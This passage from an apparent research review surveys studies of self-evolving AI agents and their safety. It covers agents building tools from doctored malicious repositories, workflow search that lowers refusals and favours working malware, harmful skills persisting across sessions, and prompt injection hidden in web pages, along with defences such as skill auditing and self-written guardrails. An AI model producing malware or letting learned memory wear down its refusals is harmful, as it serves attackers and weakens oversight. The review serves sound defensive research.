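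Agents also failed to recognize malicious code in software from the internet. When asked to turn 371 doctored copies of GitHub projects into tools, no model refused more than 7.3% of them. Somebody planted that code, so this result doesn't support the claim that agents become unsafe without an attacker. Explicitly telling Qwen3-235B to check for danger raised its refusal rate to 69.0%. In the 2026 repetition, a similar reminder cut the success rate of malicious projects from 95% to 3% with Gemini-3-Pro but left it at 89% with Seed-OSS-36B.

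The workflow experiment used AFlow, which searches for better arrangements of model calls. After 20 rounds on coding problems, its workflow was to generate three answers and have the model pick one. Coding accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, but refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. When selecting, the model tended to pick detailed, working malware over a harmless simulation.

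Selecting one of three responses could account for most of the lost refusals, even if the model is no less likely to refuse in each response. If each response had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals $0.363^3 \approx 4.8\%$ of the time. A selection step that always preferred an answer to a refusal would then produce nearly the observed drop. Three responses to the same request probably aren't independent, so the close match may be partly coincidence. Adding a safety instruction to the selection step recovered about a quarter of the lost refusals.

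### What was adapting in these experiments

Weights, memory and workflow belong to the policy, self-written tasks belong to the environment, and stored tools fall between the two. Shao and colleagues list the model route as a change to the model, but it mostly concerns adapting the policy and the environment together, because Absolute Zero and SEAgent both adjust their tasks to what the agent can do.

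The study by Shao and colleagues can't show whether joint adaptation is more dangerous than updating the policy alone, because it had no control agent trained with the same reinforcement learning on fixed tasks. The closest comparison is in the fine-tuning results, where a fixed collection of solved tasks did more harm than live self-play. The memory, tool and workflow results provide no evidence about joint adaptation, because the weights stayed frozen and no generator matched tasks to the agent's progress. The study also didn't test GenEnv, CoEvolve, RLAnything or SEAL, so the safety effects of those methods remain unknown. The memory results are the most worrying for supporters of policy-only methods, because changing the stored text alone lowered SE-Agent's refusal rate by 45 points.

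### Is the learning to blame?

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) object in *SEABench* that a before-and-after average doesn't show that learning caused a particular failure. Their benchmark pairs each evolving agent with a copy that can't evolve. An agent first works through everyday tasks for a fictional user and may rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or skills. It then faces new tasks with evolution switched off. A failure counts if the copy stays safe and a judge model traces the failure to an earlier update.

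Evolving agents built on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna usually completed more tasks than copies that did not evolve. But with all three models, and whichever part of the agent could evolve, the evolving agents had safety failures that the copies avoided. This is better causal evidence than the original study provides, but it can't be used to estimate how common such failures are, because the system revises the test tasks to find ones where only the evolving agent fails. Kimi K2.5 was also the judge, so it assessed its own behavior in a third of the model comparisons.

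Other studies report similar results. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that agents become less safe even when they learn from benign experience, and identifies experience focused on carrying out tasks as a key cause. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), agents with memory committed more violations than a memoryless agent on the same stream of emails, though the paper notes that changes in the emails over time also affect these totals.

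Recent experience can also override habits instilled by training. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B to use a coding tool, then let it build up a history of easy math problems that it could solve more efficiently without the tool. Over five rounds, with no change to the weights, its tool use on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. Skipping a tool is more a lapse in competence than a danger to anyone, but it shows that a trained habit can weaken without further training.

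Experience can also make an agent safer. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes agents that spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could rewrite their own core instructions. The researchers gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models and tested each model against 30 attacks that hide commands in web pages. The number of successful attacks fell for every model, by one to six out of 30. Much of the popular content on Moltbook was about security, which probably explains the improvement. An agent's safety seems to depend more on what it reads and what earns it praise than on whether it changes.

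### Defenses that learn

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a harmful procedure survives as a saved skill. Agents alternated between malicious and harmless tasks, then did three harmless tasks in a new session, keeping only their skill library. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and in 15 of them the harmful behavior carried over to the new session. Because an attacker wrote half of the earlier tasks, the results are evidence that harm persists but not that it arises unprompted.

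Their defense, SafeEvolve, checks each skill when the agent saves it and again when the agent reuses it. One component marks unsafe passages, and another can delete or narrow them but never add text. SafeEvolve also retires skills that repeatedly lead to harm. With the agent OpenClaw, harm in the new session fell from 16 of 75 tasks (21.3%) to three (4.0%). The repairs also removed some useful steps. A variant that tests repaired skills on harmless tasks cut harm by 16.0 points and kept the completion rate within 1.3 points of the undefended agent's.

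A defense can also expand by writing its own tools. In Yang, Liu and colleagues' *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026), a system called EVOLVE identifies a risk in an agent's planned actions and writes a small program to check for it. It merges that program with similar ones from earlier cases, and a separate auditor inspects the merged program before reuse. EVOLVE had the highest F1 score, which balances missed dangers against false alarms, in all 12 combinations of three benchmarks and four models. It beat the next-best method by 9.0%, 7.4% and 41.1% on the three benchmarks. These average about 19%, slightly below the 22% in the paper's abstract.

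The audit matters because the guardrails can be faulty. On average, more than 20% of new tools contained vulnerabilities. In programming tasks with DeepSeek, auditing cut the share from 44.8% to 8.2%, according to a judge model. There is weaker evidence that accumulating tools helps. Without the merging step, F1 on one benchmark fell only from 0.91 to 0.89, whereas replacing the search for new risks with a fixed list lowered it to 0.64. Most of the benefit on that benchmark came from writing a check for the case at hand. These benchmarks test whether a given interaction is safe, so they don't show whether the guardrails can keep up with an agent that is also learning.

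Joint adaptation can also serve as a defense. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) trains one model as both attacker and defender, so the attacks become harder as the defenses improve. The paper reports that attacks succeeded much less often and that the model largely kept its general abilities. A system that rewrites its tasks could therefore practice safety too, which Absolute Zero's coding tasks did not cover.
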